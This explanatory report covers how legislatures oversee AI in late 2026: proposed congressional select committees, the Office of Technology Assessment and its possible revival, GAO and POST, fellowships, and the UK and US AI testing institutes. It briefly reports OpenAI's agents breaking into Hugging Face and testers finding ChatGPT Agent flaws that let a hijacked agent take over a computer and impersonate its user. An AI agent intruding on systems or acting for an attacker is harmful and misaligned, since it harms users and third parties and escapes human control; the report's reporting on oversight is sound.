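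Only a small part of this agenda became law. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate roadmap had asked committees to consider legislation on this subject. But Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill, and the existing commerce committees handled it. Congress has also included AI provisions in its annual defence acts, some intended to speed up the military's use of the technology.

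In September 2026 the United States still had no federal law overseeing AI models themselves. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that earlier working groups had not got bills beyond basic proposals and roadmaps. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* described divisions within the parties as well as between them. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wanted a ban on superintelligent AI, while others on his side wanted tougher safety reviews or mandatory reporting. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. Speaker Mike Johnson, also a Republican, opposed emergency action because he thought rushed regulation would make the country lose its race with China. A committee could help members negotiate these disagreements, but only if they wanted to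 reach a deal.

The House task force also left nobody in charge of its recommendations. Center for AI Policy's *Congress Should Renew the Bipartisan AI Task Force* argued that the task force's members and staff had built a shared understanding that would be lost if the work stopped, and proposed a permanent task force or a standing committee. Obernolte wanted a select committee. In February, he told Axios (2025) that existing committees were pushing back because they thought "we want to steal their jurisdiction away", an aim he denied.

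Obernolte's later experience shows how little authority the task force gave its chair. When he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed AI legislation, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chair for AI bills instead, according to the Miami Herald.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

The idea of a select committee returned in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and a departing Anthropic researcher had warned that companies were building systems they could not control. House Democrats discussed creating one if they won the midterm elections. In the Senate, Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the leaders of both parties on 9 September for a bipartisan committee starting with the next Congress.

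Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar request on 24 September. He wrote that the committee would "complement, not displace" existing committees by holding hearings, developing recommendations and coordinating work across the Senate, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). He thought task forces and caucuses had helped members learn but could not provide sustained oversight. His letter gave no details of the committee's membership or jurisdiction, the points most likely to be disputed. Other proposals included a temporary commission of outside experts, which *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) recommended.

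After the elections, the committee became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. John Hickenlooper of Colorado had endorsed neither Schumer nor his challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. He wrote to both asking for a select committee to bring the AI debate together, and said the next leader should have a plan for regulation ready on the first day. The Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything."

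Van Hollen supported the idea but called for a joint committee in a letter to Hickenlooper on 23 November, described in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). The joint committee would be bipartisan, hear from a range of experts and develop legislation, while existing committees would get a stronger oversight role. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. To strengthen existing committees and create a new one, he would probably have had to decide which of them would handle the main safety bill.

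The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, proposed a joint select committee to deal with the danger of AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls the potential threat from this automated research significant and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. The subject suits a joint committee fairly well because it concerns commerce, science and national security at once, and members of both chambers could work on the same text from the start. But some of the work has begun without one. Politico reported, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, that Trahan was reworking her bill with Obernolte to include disclosure and audit requirements for automated research.

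Even senators who wanted strong action on AI did not automatically support a new committee. Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI out of his committee and others "makes no sense". He was about to lose the chair to the Democrats, so he was not simply protecting his own position. He also hoped that both parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics, including which subjects the new committee would cover. Sanders, who was supporting Van Hollen for leader and expected to chair the health, education and labour committee, did not immediately endorse the plan either.

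There was similar resistance in the House. Hakeem Jeffries, who was set to become Speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select committee. But in November, according to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions.

Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December. He had taken no public position on a committee, and Hickenlooper no longer had an endorsement to bargain with. Schumer's spokeswoman had told the Associated Press that he was working closely with incoming committee heads on an AI agenda for January. This suggests that he would start with the existing committees, though it doesn't rule out a new one. As of 3 December, no committee chair was official, and Democrats had a month to decide before the new Congress met.

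### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

While their leaders were undecided, 26 members of the House formed an informal group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which launched on 19 November 2026. Seven of its founders were Republicans. Its co-chairs are two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas.

A caucus cannot issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor, and it usually depends on staff from its members' offices. But any member of Congress can introduce a bill, so the caucus can help members agree on a draft and find supporters in both parties. In September, before the caucus existed, Beyer organised a bipartisan letter urging House leaders to advance legislation on AI security and oversight. According to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*, both Obernolte and Trahan signed it.

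The caucus also plans to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it. Members would use their contacts in companies, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress. They may get a useful account from a few phone calls long before a committee could obtain documents. But a company under investigation has good reason to leave out embarrassing facts, and the caucus would need a committee chair to issue a subpoena to compel a fuller answer.

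### Europe and Australia

The European Parliament had a temporary special committee on AI from 2020 to 2022, which studied the subject broadly but had no power over legislation. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Parliament's other committees spent months disputing who should lead on it. That December, party leaders gave the job jointly to the committees on the internal market and on civil liberties. Dragoș Tudorache, who had chaired the special committee, became one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators and brought some of that committee's expertise to the law.

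In June 2026 the Parliament faced a call to create a standing committee on AI. Because the main law would already be in place, the committee would mainly oversee how regulators apply it and work on amendments. Permanence is more valuable for this work than for a single inquiry, because members can compare what officials promise one year with what they have done by the next. The committee would still have to agree on how to divide responsibilities with the two committees that negotiated the Act.

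In 2025, the Australian parliament's joint committee that audits public accounts recommended a parliamentary AI committee. Because the audit committee examines spending across the whole government, it can notice patterns that a committee following one department would miss. It was mainly concerned with the government's own use of AI, whereas Americans wanted a committee chiefly to supervise companies.

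Australia's joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI less than two weeks after the public learned of the Medicare breach. Its members didn't first have to argue over which committee should hold the hearing.

### One committee or several

The main argument for a single committee on AI is that dividing the subject among several makes oversight harder. Oversight of American chip exports to China, for example, is split. In late 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released export licensing records while the Senate Banking Committee prepared to question Nvidia's chief executive. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who complained that the committee's exclusion from interviews with Nvidia executives "may delay getting to the truth". A single committee could hear all the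 evidence together and keep staff who understood it.

It might also win votes. Trump has repeatedly maintained that AI needs little regulation, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate:

House: 290 − 259 = 31 more votes

Senate: 67 − 56 = 11 more votes

Democrats would therefore need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat voted for the bill. A committee in which members of both parties had spent months examining the same incidents could help win their votes. The China committee is some evidence that this can happen, though members of Congress agreed about China much more than they do about regulating AI.

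The case for leaving AI to existing committees is that it raises different problems in different settings. A committee that has spent years on medical devices may write better rules for AI in hospitals than a group of AI specialists. Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* reports that even the House task force, which existed to look at AI as a whole, recommended regulating it sector by sector and in small steps. Existing committees also have staff, subpoena powers and draft bills. A new one would spend part of a two-year Congress hiring people and learning the subject.

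This argument is weaker for dangers that come from the most advanced models themselves, whatever industry uses them. A model that can break into computer systems poses much the same problem to a hospital as to a bank. Sector committees could write rules for how hospitals and banks protect themselves, but there might be nobody writing rules for the company that trained the model.

One committee may also be easier for companies to influence, because if it controlled every AI bill, they could concentrate their lobbying on its members. With several committees, a company that won over one chair would still face others who could hold hearings. House Democrats formed a party commission on AI in December 2025. The Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission* (2025) lists Lofgren and Pallone, the senior Democrats on the science and commerce committees, among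 its co-chairs. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* reports that a review of campaign finance records by The Lever, an investigative outlet, found that the commission's five leaders had received outsized support from AI-linked donors. This does not prove that the money changed anyone's views, since donors often support politicians who already agree with them.

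Most of these objections apply to a committee with exclusive power over AI bills. A select committee with subpoena power but no control over bills would take less power from existing chairs, and it could draw members from their committees. But the chairs could ignore its recommendations, as they mostly did with those of the roadmap and the task force.

In June 2002 the House dealt with that problem by creating a temporary select committee with power over a single bill, which would establish the Department of Homeland Security. Standing committees had until 12 July to send recommendations, and the select committee combined them into one text, which the House passed on 26 July. The same procedure could work for a bill on advanced AI models, although in 2002 the President had asked for the bill. Existing committees would keep responsibility for hospitals, banks and other sectors.

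## Technology assessment offices and technical staff for legislators

Members of whichever committees handle AI will need technical advice from people with no commercial interest in their decisions. *Technology assessment* is expert analysis, for legislators, of a technology's possible effects and the policy options. The US Congress had an agency for this, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), from 1972 to 1995, and several other parliaments copied the idea. Congress has since relied on its auditors, its general research service and technical staff on loan from outside organisations.

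### How OTA produced a report

Congress created OTA largely because it disliked depending on the executive branch for technical advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on the scientists who had thought of a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Legislators who learn about AI from company briefings have much the same problem.

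A study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could act alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The request went to the Technology Assessment Board, which had six senators and six representatives. Each party held half the seats regardless of which controlled Congress, so neither could approve a study alone. OTA's director sat on the board without a vote.

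Once the board had approved a study, a small staff team worked out the questions, hired contractors for specialised parts and convened a panel of outside experts and interested groups. Panel members criticised the drafts but did not have to agree with them, or with one another. After peer review, OTA published a report, typically 100 to 300 pages long, that set out several policies Congress could adopt and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one.

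Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had worked for a House committee, argued that this suited Congress because many members want a trustworthy account of their options but do not want to be told what to do. Richard Sclove, in a report for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, objected that the approach made policy analysis look more objective than it can be. Someone still has to decide which questions to ask and which consequences matter.

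A 1980 OTA study of explosives shows how this worked. Congress was considering a bill to make manufacturers add chemical markers, called taggants, that would help police trace a bomb after it went off. Manufacturers said taggants were costly and ineffective. According to The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, OTA found that taggants could help the police but raised real concerns about safety and cost, and it laid out the options without choosing between them. Congress sided with the manufacturers, but it could check their claims against OTA's analysis.

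OTA cost about $22 million a year when it closed, and for its last decade the law capped its permanent staff at 143. Staff counts of around 200 probably include contractors. OTA produced about 750 publications, or roughly 33 a year, counting background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

The powers of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would still be useful for AI. Its board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, and federal agencies had to give OTA information on request. But the law barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so a revived office could examine a developer's test results but would have to rely on others, such as a government AI institute, to test the models.

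### OTA and the polygraph

OTA's influence is easiest to trace in its work on the polygraph. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs more widely to find out who was leaking classified information. Congress asked OTA whether the machines worked. OTA concluded that they could register signs of stress but could not reliably tell whether the person was lying or anxious for some other reason. Congress temporarily blocked the expansion while it considered the evidence. It drew on OTA's findings again when it passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which bars most private employers from using polygraphs on their staff.

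Trade unions had opposed the tests for years, so OTA does not deserve all the credit, but Congress asked a specific question, got an answer and acted on it twice. Many other claims about OTA's influence are weaker. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from a group that wants the office back, credits a 1994 report on the health risks of Kuwait's oil fires with helping to bring about a 1998 law on Gulf War veterans. The report came first and covered the same subject, but it may have had little to do with the law.

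### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising smaller government, and the new House Speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted Congress to cut its own budget too. Congress gave the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) $3.6 million to close down, and its funding ended in February 1996. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so the office still legally exists, but it has no budget and no appointed board.

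The official reason was that OTA duplicated the work of other bodies. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the spending bill in the House, admitted that OTA had "done a good job" but said that others could do the same work. He named the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, and the National Academy of Sciences. Later events weaken his claim. Congress briefly commissioned more work from the National Academies, then returned to its earlier level. GAO did not produce its first technology assessment until 2002 and had completed only 16 by 2019.

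The complaint that OTA was slow was more reasonable. *The Congressional Futures Office* (Tudor and Warner, 2019), a Harvard proposal for a different kind of office, reports that by the early 1990s a typical assessment took 18 months and cost $500,000 in direct expenses. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. OTA also offered briefings, testimony and short memoranda, and in its early years some critics complained that it produced too many short analyses.

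The accusations of bias centred on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shield the United States from ballistic missiles. OTA's work questioned whether the technology could do what its supporters claimed. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls in general but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the missile shield. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the disputed paper, and they told him not to withdraw it, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Democrats controlled the House from OTA's founding until 1995, so Republicans were likely to be suspicious of OTA whatever it published. Yet in 1993 the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, think tanks on the right and the centre-left, concluded that members of both parties found OTA highly credible.

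OTA also had few defenders outside a small group of senior members. Tudor and Warner report that about a quarter of its studies were for committees chaired by members of its own board. A first-term representative on a minor committee could not request a study and had little reason to defend the office. Two of its best-known defenders in 1995 were the Republicans Charles Grassley, who had served on the board since 1987, and Amo Houghton, who proposed moving OTA into CRS, cutting 50 of its 190 jobs and giving it a budget of $15 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee thought the merger would harm CRS, and Houghton's plan failed.

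OTA probably closed when it did mainly because abolishing it was a symbolic budget cut and it lacked defenders. Members had complained about duplication and quality since at least 1979 and about bias since the early 1980s, but Congress had kept funding it. In 1995 the new majority was looking for something to abolish, and OTA was small enough to close without disrupting most members' work. The accusation of bias mattered more afterwards, because it gave Republicans a reason not to bring the office back.

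### The attempts to revive it

Rush Holt, a Democratic representative and physicist, introduced bills or budget amendments to restore the Office of Technology Assessment in four Congresses between 2001 and 2014. In 2014 he asked for only $2.5 million, and the House voted the request down. Chuck Hagel, a Republican senator, supported $25 million a year in the 2007–2008 Congress, also without success. Tudor and Warner found that votes on these proposals divided almost entirely along party lines.

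The closest attempt came in 2019, when the House passed a spending bill that included $6 million for OTA. While that bill was pending, the National Academy of Public Administration published a study that Congress had commissioned the year before on its need for scientific advice. The study recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and creating a small office for a congressional science adviser, along with a council to coordinate the work. The final spending act, in December, included no money for OTA.

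Because Congress had been building up GAO's capacity since 2002, the study did not evaluate revival, though opponents could cite it as expert advice against the idea. It found that members still wanted more personal advice from experts, shorter reports and earlier warning of new technologies. According to AIP, interviewees also asked for a standing list of experts to call for advice or as witnesses. Congress adopted only part of the recommendations. In written testimony, Mark Takano, the California Democrat who took over the campaign from Holt, complained that Congress had given GAO and CRS more money but had not created the adviser's office (Takano 2024).

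Support in the House then seemed to fade. Takano's bill to modernise OTA had 51 co-sponsors in the 2019–2020 Congress, 31 in the next and 11 in the one after. On 2 May 2025, 34 House Democrats signed a letter asking for $6 million for OTA in the 2026 budget (Duffany 2025, *Bring back the OTA*). Congress enacted that budget in November 2025 without funding OTA, although total legislative branch funding rose. The $6 million would have been less than 0.1% of the $7.1 billion total.

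Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) lists the bodies that the 2027 spending bill would fund, and OTA is again not among them. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version 34 to 28 in May 2026, after rejecting an amendment to give GAO more money. By the end of July, neither chamber had passed a version of the bill.

On 29 October 2026 Takano tried again, this time with a Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, the former chair of the House AI task force. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, their bill would rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and change it in ways that respond to the old complaints:

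- Any member could ask for technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have to reply within 14 days.
- The board would still approve major assessments, but would have to balance requests from the two parties as far as practicable.
- The director would publish a yearly count of requests and completed work by party.
- The office could appoint scientists and engineers from universities and companies for up to a year, with safeguards against conflicts of interest.

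The bill does not specify any funding, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*. It will probably lapse in January because Congress has so little time left to pass it. But the 1972 act is still in force, so Democrats could reopen OTA by putting money for it in a spending bill and appointing a board. The spending bill would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and the President's signature, but a few million dollars inside a larger bill may be easier to pass than a law about AI.

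The $6 million usually requested would only be enough to start an office. Transformer puts OTA's last budget at $45 million in today's money, and Zach Graves, who has long argued for its revival, thinks an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million. A small office might produce too little to win new supporters before the next change of majority. It would also be a less tempting target for budget cuts, though the size of OTA's budget did not protect it in 1995.

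### GAO's technology team

The main substitute in Washington is GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, created in 2019. It has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. By September 2025 it had published nearly 40 technology assessments, including one that year on the environmental and human effects of generative AI. It also writes two-page explainers, such as one on AI agents in September 2025, and advises members and their staff directly.

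This is a large improvement on the 16 assessments of the previous 17 years, and Congress pays for all of it. But the long assessments are slow, as OTA's were. In 2019 a Senate staffer working on facial recognition told Tudor and Warner that GAO would need six to eight months just to staff a study, so the staffer was doing the research alone.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is nonpartisan, but unlike the former Office of Technology Assessment, it has no board of legislators overseeing its technology work. GAO's technology assessment team also audits federal science programmes, and people who spoke to the National Academy of Public Administration worried that audits would take staff away from assessments. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls the team "better than nothing".

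Its budget also depends on how Congress feels about the rest of GAO, which investigates whether presidents spend money as Congress directed. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by 49%. GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that he would have to cut staff by 63%, end all technical assistance and limit investment in science and technology. The final act did not make that cut. In 2026 House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Legislative Branch* claimed that the new House bill would eliminate over 1,000 GAO jobs. That is a partisan description of a bill that had not become law, but it shows the risk of housing technical advice in an agency that can anger the majority for unrelated reasons. OTA had no parent agency, although its own work on missile defence angered many people.

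### The UK and German offices

The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 with money from donors. Parliament took over its funding in 1993 and later made the office permanent. POST serves both the Commons and the Lords, and its board includes MPs, peers and outside experts.

POST's best-known product is the POSTnote, a briefing of a few pages that summarises the evidence on a subject without recommending a policy. POST staff interview researchers, officials, companies and campaigners, then send the draft to outside reviewers. Producing a note takes months rather than a year or more. Doctoral students on three-month placements write many of the notes, often with funding from research councils, learned societies or charities. POST published an explainer on AI in December 2023 and a briefing on AI's policy implications in January 2024.

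POST's short format costs little to produce and suits busy MPs, but a few pages cannot compare options in as much depth as an OTA report. A summary of what each side believed could not have settled a technical dispute like the one over taggants. Members of Congress also need more from their technology office than MPs do, because they write more of their own laws.

Germany's Bundestag still has an office closer to the OTA model. The office published a study of generative AI about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Proper assessments therefore do not seem to require the delay seen in American ones, although one fast study does not show that the German office could routinely work at this speed.

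### Fellows and the people who pay them

A fellowship puts a technical expert in a congressional office, usually for about a year. TechCongress places technologists with members and committees, and the Horizon Fellowship also places them in federal agencies. A fellow can respond faster than any assessment office, whether by answering a question the same afternoon, rewriting a clause before a vote, or telling a member which part of a company's testimony to challenge.

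Fellows cost the office little or nothing because someone else pays them. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding Horizon fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Critics pointed to the foundation's links with leading AI companies. They worried that the fellows would draw attention away from harms already happening and towards speculative catastrophes, and would favour licensing rules that suited the largest companies. Two months later, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were helping to fund AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society.

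Horizon replied that its fellowship does not exist to promote particular policies. Fellows also work for the member who takes them on, and that member can ignore their advice. Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships are broadly positive, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for this expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

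The concern is reasonable even if no donor gives a fellow instructions. A funder can influence Congress by choosing which subjects to support and which applicants to train. Fellows who hope to work for a foundation or company afterwards may also avoid offending it. These effects are hard to detect, and having a donor does not prove that they occurred. A fellow who worries about extreme risks may have been hired because of that worry, or may have developed it through years of technical work.

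The danger is greatest when a fellow is the only person in an office who understands the subject, because nobody else can tell when the advice is one-sided. An independent assessment office would give members someone else to check with. Publishing the names of a fellowship's donors would also help, as would spreading the cost among donors who disagree about AI.

Congress sometimes takes over projects that donors started. TechCongress ran a pilot that placed a small group of fellows in the House to improve its digital services. Its *CDS Pilot Report* thanks the Ford Foundation and Schmidt Futures, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, for their support. The House then set up its own digital service in 2022. POST similarly began with outside funding before Parliament took over. Outside money may be easier to defend when it pays for a trial that the legislature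 will later fund than when it pays for AI advice indefinitely.

### An office to help Congress use AI

POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures adopt technology, has proposed a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, or C-TECH. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) asked a House subcommittee for $1 million to start the nonpartisan office with six staff. They would hold office hours to answer questions and train House members and staff to use approved AI tools. Unlike OTA, the office would not assess what AI might do to jobs or national security. It also would not comment on bills.

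Better tools could still ease Congress's shortage of expertise. Tudor and Warner argue that Congress has plenty of information but too little capacity to absorb it. The staff of the House and Senate science committees shrank by 42% between 1985 and 2015, while inflation-adjusted lobbying spending grew sixfold between 1983 and 2013. If an aide could use AI to compare 30 submissions on a bill in an hour, an assessment office would have less to do.

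CRS tested six AI models over two years on summaries of about 1,000 bills, and less than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met*. Some of those models were presumably out of date by June 2026, when CRS reported the results, and newer ones may do better. Wilson had argued in March that CRS was asking for perfection, which no AI system can offer, and that funding a larger platform on those terms would be a waste. But CRS has a reason to be strict. Both parties trust its work partly because it makes few mistakes, and a false statement in a bill summary could mislead hundreds of offices at once.

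The four substitutes differ most in how fast they respond and who pays.

| | Speed | Independence | Who pays | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO technology team | Short explainers between long assessments | Nonpartisan agency, but no board of legislators | Congress | Assessments of generative AI, explainer on AI agents |
| POST | Months | Board of MPs, peers and outside experts | Parliament, with outside funding for many placements | Explainer and policy briefing, 2023–2024 |
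| Fellowships | Same day | Answer to the member, but donors choose what to fund | Mostly foundations and companies | Advice on bills and hearings |
| C-TECH (proposed) | Training and office hours | Nonpartisan House office | The House | Help with AI tools, no policy analysis |

### Slow reports on a fast subject

An 18-month report on AI sounds almost useless. At Anthropic's estimated doubling time of four months, the length of task that AI systems can complete would grow by a factor of about 23 over one typical OTA study:

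18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 doublings, and 2^4.5 ≈ 23.

Any chapter on what the best models can do would be badly out of date by the time it was published. So would a one-year study, because the length of tasks that models can complete would grow eightfold during that year.

But Congress is slow too. A study begun when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would have been ready in about May 2024, seven months before the House task force reported. Congress had still not made a decision by September 2026, so Walker's complaint that reports arrived after the decision would not have applied.

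Much of what Congress needs to know about AI also changes more slowly than the models. An assessment could compare ways of making companies report incidents, drawing on examples from aviation and medicine. It could examine who should pay when an AI agent damages someone else's computers, or what an outside auditor needs to see. The polygraph study was useful for years because it answered a basic question about what the machine could detect. In November 2001, after someone mailed anthrax to the Senate, lawmakers at a hearing cited a 1993 OTA report on weapons of mass destruction, even though the office had closed more than five years earlier.

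Technology assessment offices should keep slow analysis separate from facts that change. An office could publish a long assessment of how to regulate advanced models and update a short account of their abilities every few months. The Takano and Obernolte bill is a step toward this because it combines major assessments with 14-day replies. Two weeks is too short for a panel of outside experts, though, and hurried staff may have to ask AI companies for the facts. The office would need to make clear in each reply which claims it had checked.

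A small office might also struggle to do both jobs. At OTA's final cost per job, adjusted for inflation, $6 million would pay for about 25 people:

$45 million ÷ 190 jobs ≈ $237,000 per job

$6 million ÷ $237,000 ≈ 25 jobs

If each of Congress's 535 voting members asked one question a year, those 25 people would together have to answer about ten a week. Each answer would have a legal deadline, while the long assessments would have none. CRS has already had this problem. One former researcher there, quoted by the Center for Study of Responsive Law, described spending more and more time helping congressional staff respond to constituents. Unless Congress sets aside some staff and money for long studies, the quick questions will probably crowd them out.

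## Government AI institutes, scientific panels and expert commissions

A revived Office of Technology Assessment would still need another body to test AI models. The UK and the United States each have a government institute that can do this. The European Union and the United Nations have part-time scientific panels on AI, and Congress has sometimes appointed temporary commissions to study a new danger and propose laws. These are all *expert advisory bodies*, which inform decisions but do not make them. Their usefulness depends mostly on what companies and agencies are willing to show them and whether anyone has to respond to their conclusions.

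### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments needed to understand AI better to regulate it effectively. AISI tests leading models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. It shares its findings with developers and with British and allied officials, and publishes some of them.

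AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and employs over 100 technical staff. The American institute's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV. That would make AISI's budget roughly $80 million a year. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, though that money may have to last several years.

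No Act of Parliament governs AISI, and it gets access to models through voluntary agreements with the major developers. British law does not require a company to give AISI access to a model or to delay a release because of its findings, and ministers can ignore its advice.

### The US centre

President Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. In 2025 the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By late November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change reflects President Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". Roll Call's *AI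 ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he thinks the word "makes it sound fake".

The centre's funding has been small from the start. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for 2026 and set aside $10 million of it for the centre, according to ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation posted. The think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund:

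$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million

IFP estimates that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year. The administration's 2027 budget request for the centre is $28 million, up from $11 million, but it would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, according to budget slides NIST presented in June 2026. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, had told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported.

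More money from Congress would not fix the centre's other problems. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its safety reports. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House in June about reports that someone had ordered the centre to stop (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*), and Congress asked more questions in August. Two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

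The US government's terms for testing models are also secret. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether a model that passed had faced a hard test.

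### When a finding changes a decision

The clearest case of a finding leading to action came in 2025, when the US centre tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. In September, OpenAI reported that the testers had found two new security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could have taken control of the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

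The testers found a specific problem that OpenAI could easily fix and had strong reasons to fix. A finding that called for a six-month delay would test the relationship much more.

AISI's influence on ministers is harder to measure. On 29 November 2026 it sent a letter to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July. It warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that current safety methods had "significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham quoted the letter to the Commons Liaison Committee the next day. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists what he announced:

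- He would chair a new cabinet committee on AI.
- The UK would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.
- AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

Not all of this was due to the letter. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, pointed out that Burnham had already promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency. Byrne (2026) adds in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, his account of the hearing, that his committee had set out many of the same principles a fortnight earlier. Still, Burnham had been discussing the risks with AISI for several days and chose to quote and publish its warning, which is more attention than most advisory bodies get from a prime minister.

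### Voluntary access and independence

An institute that tests models by agreement with companies has to stay on good terms with them. In return, it can see models before release, talk to the engineers who built them and sometimes test them with the safeguards switched off. But it has reason to be careful about what it publishes, because a company that feels ill-treated might later give it less time for testing or an older version of a model. Outsiders cannot easily detect this pressure, because an institute that softened its report would not say so.

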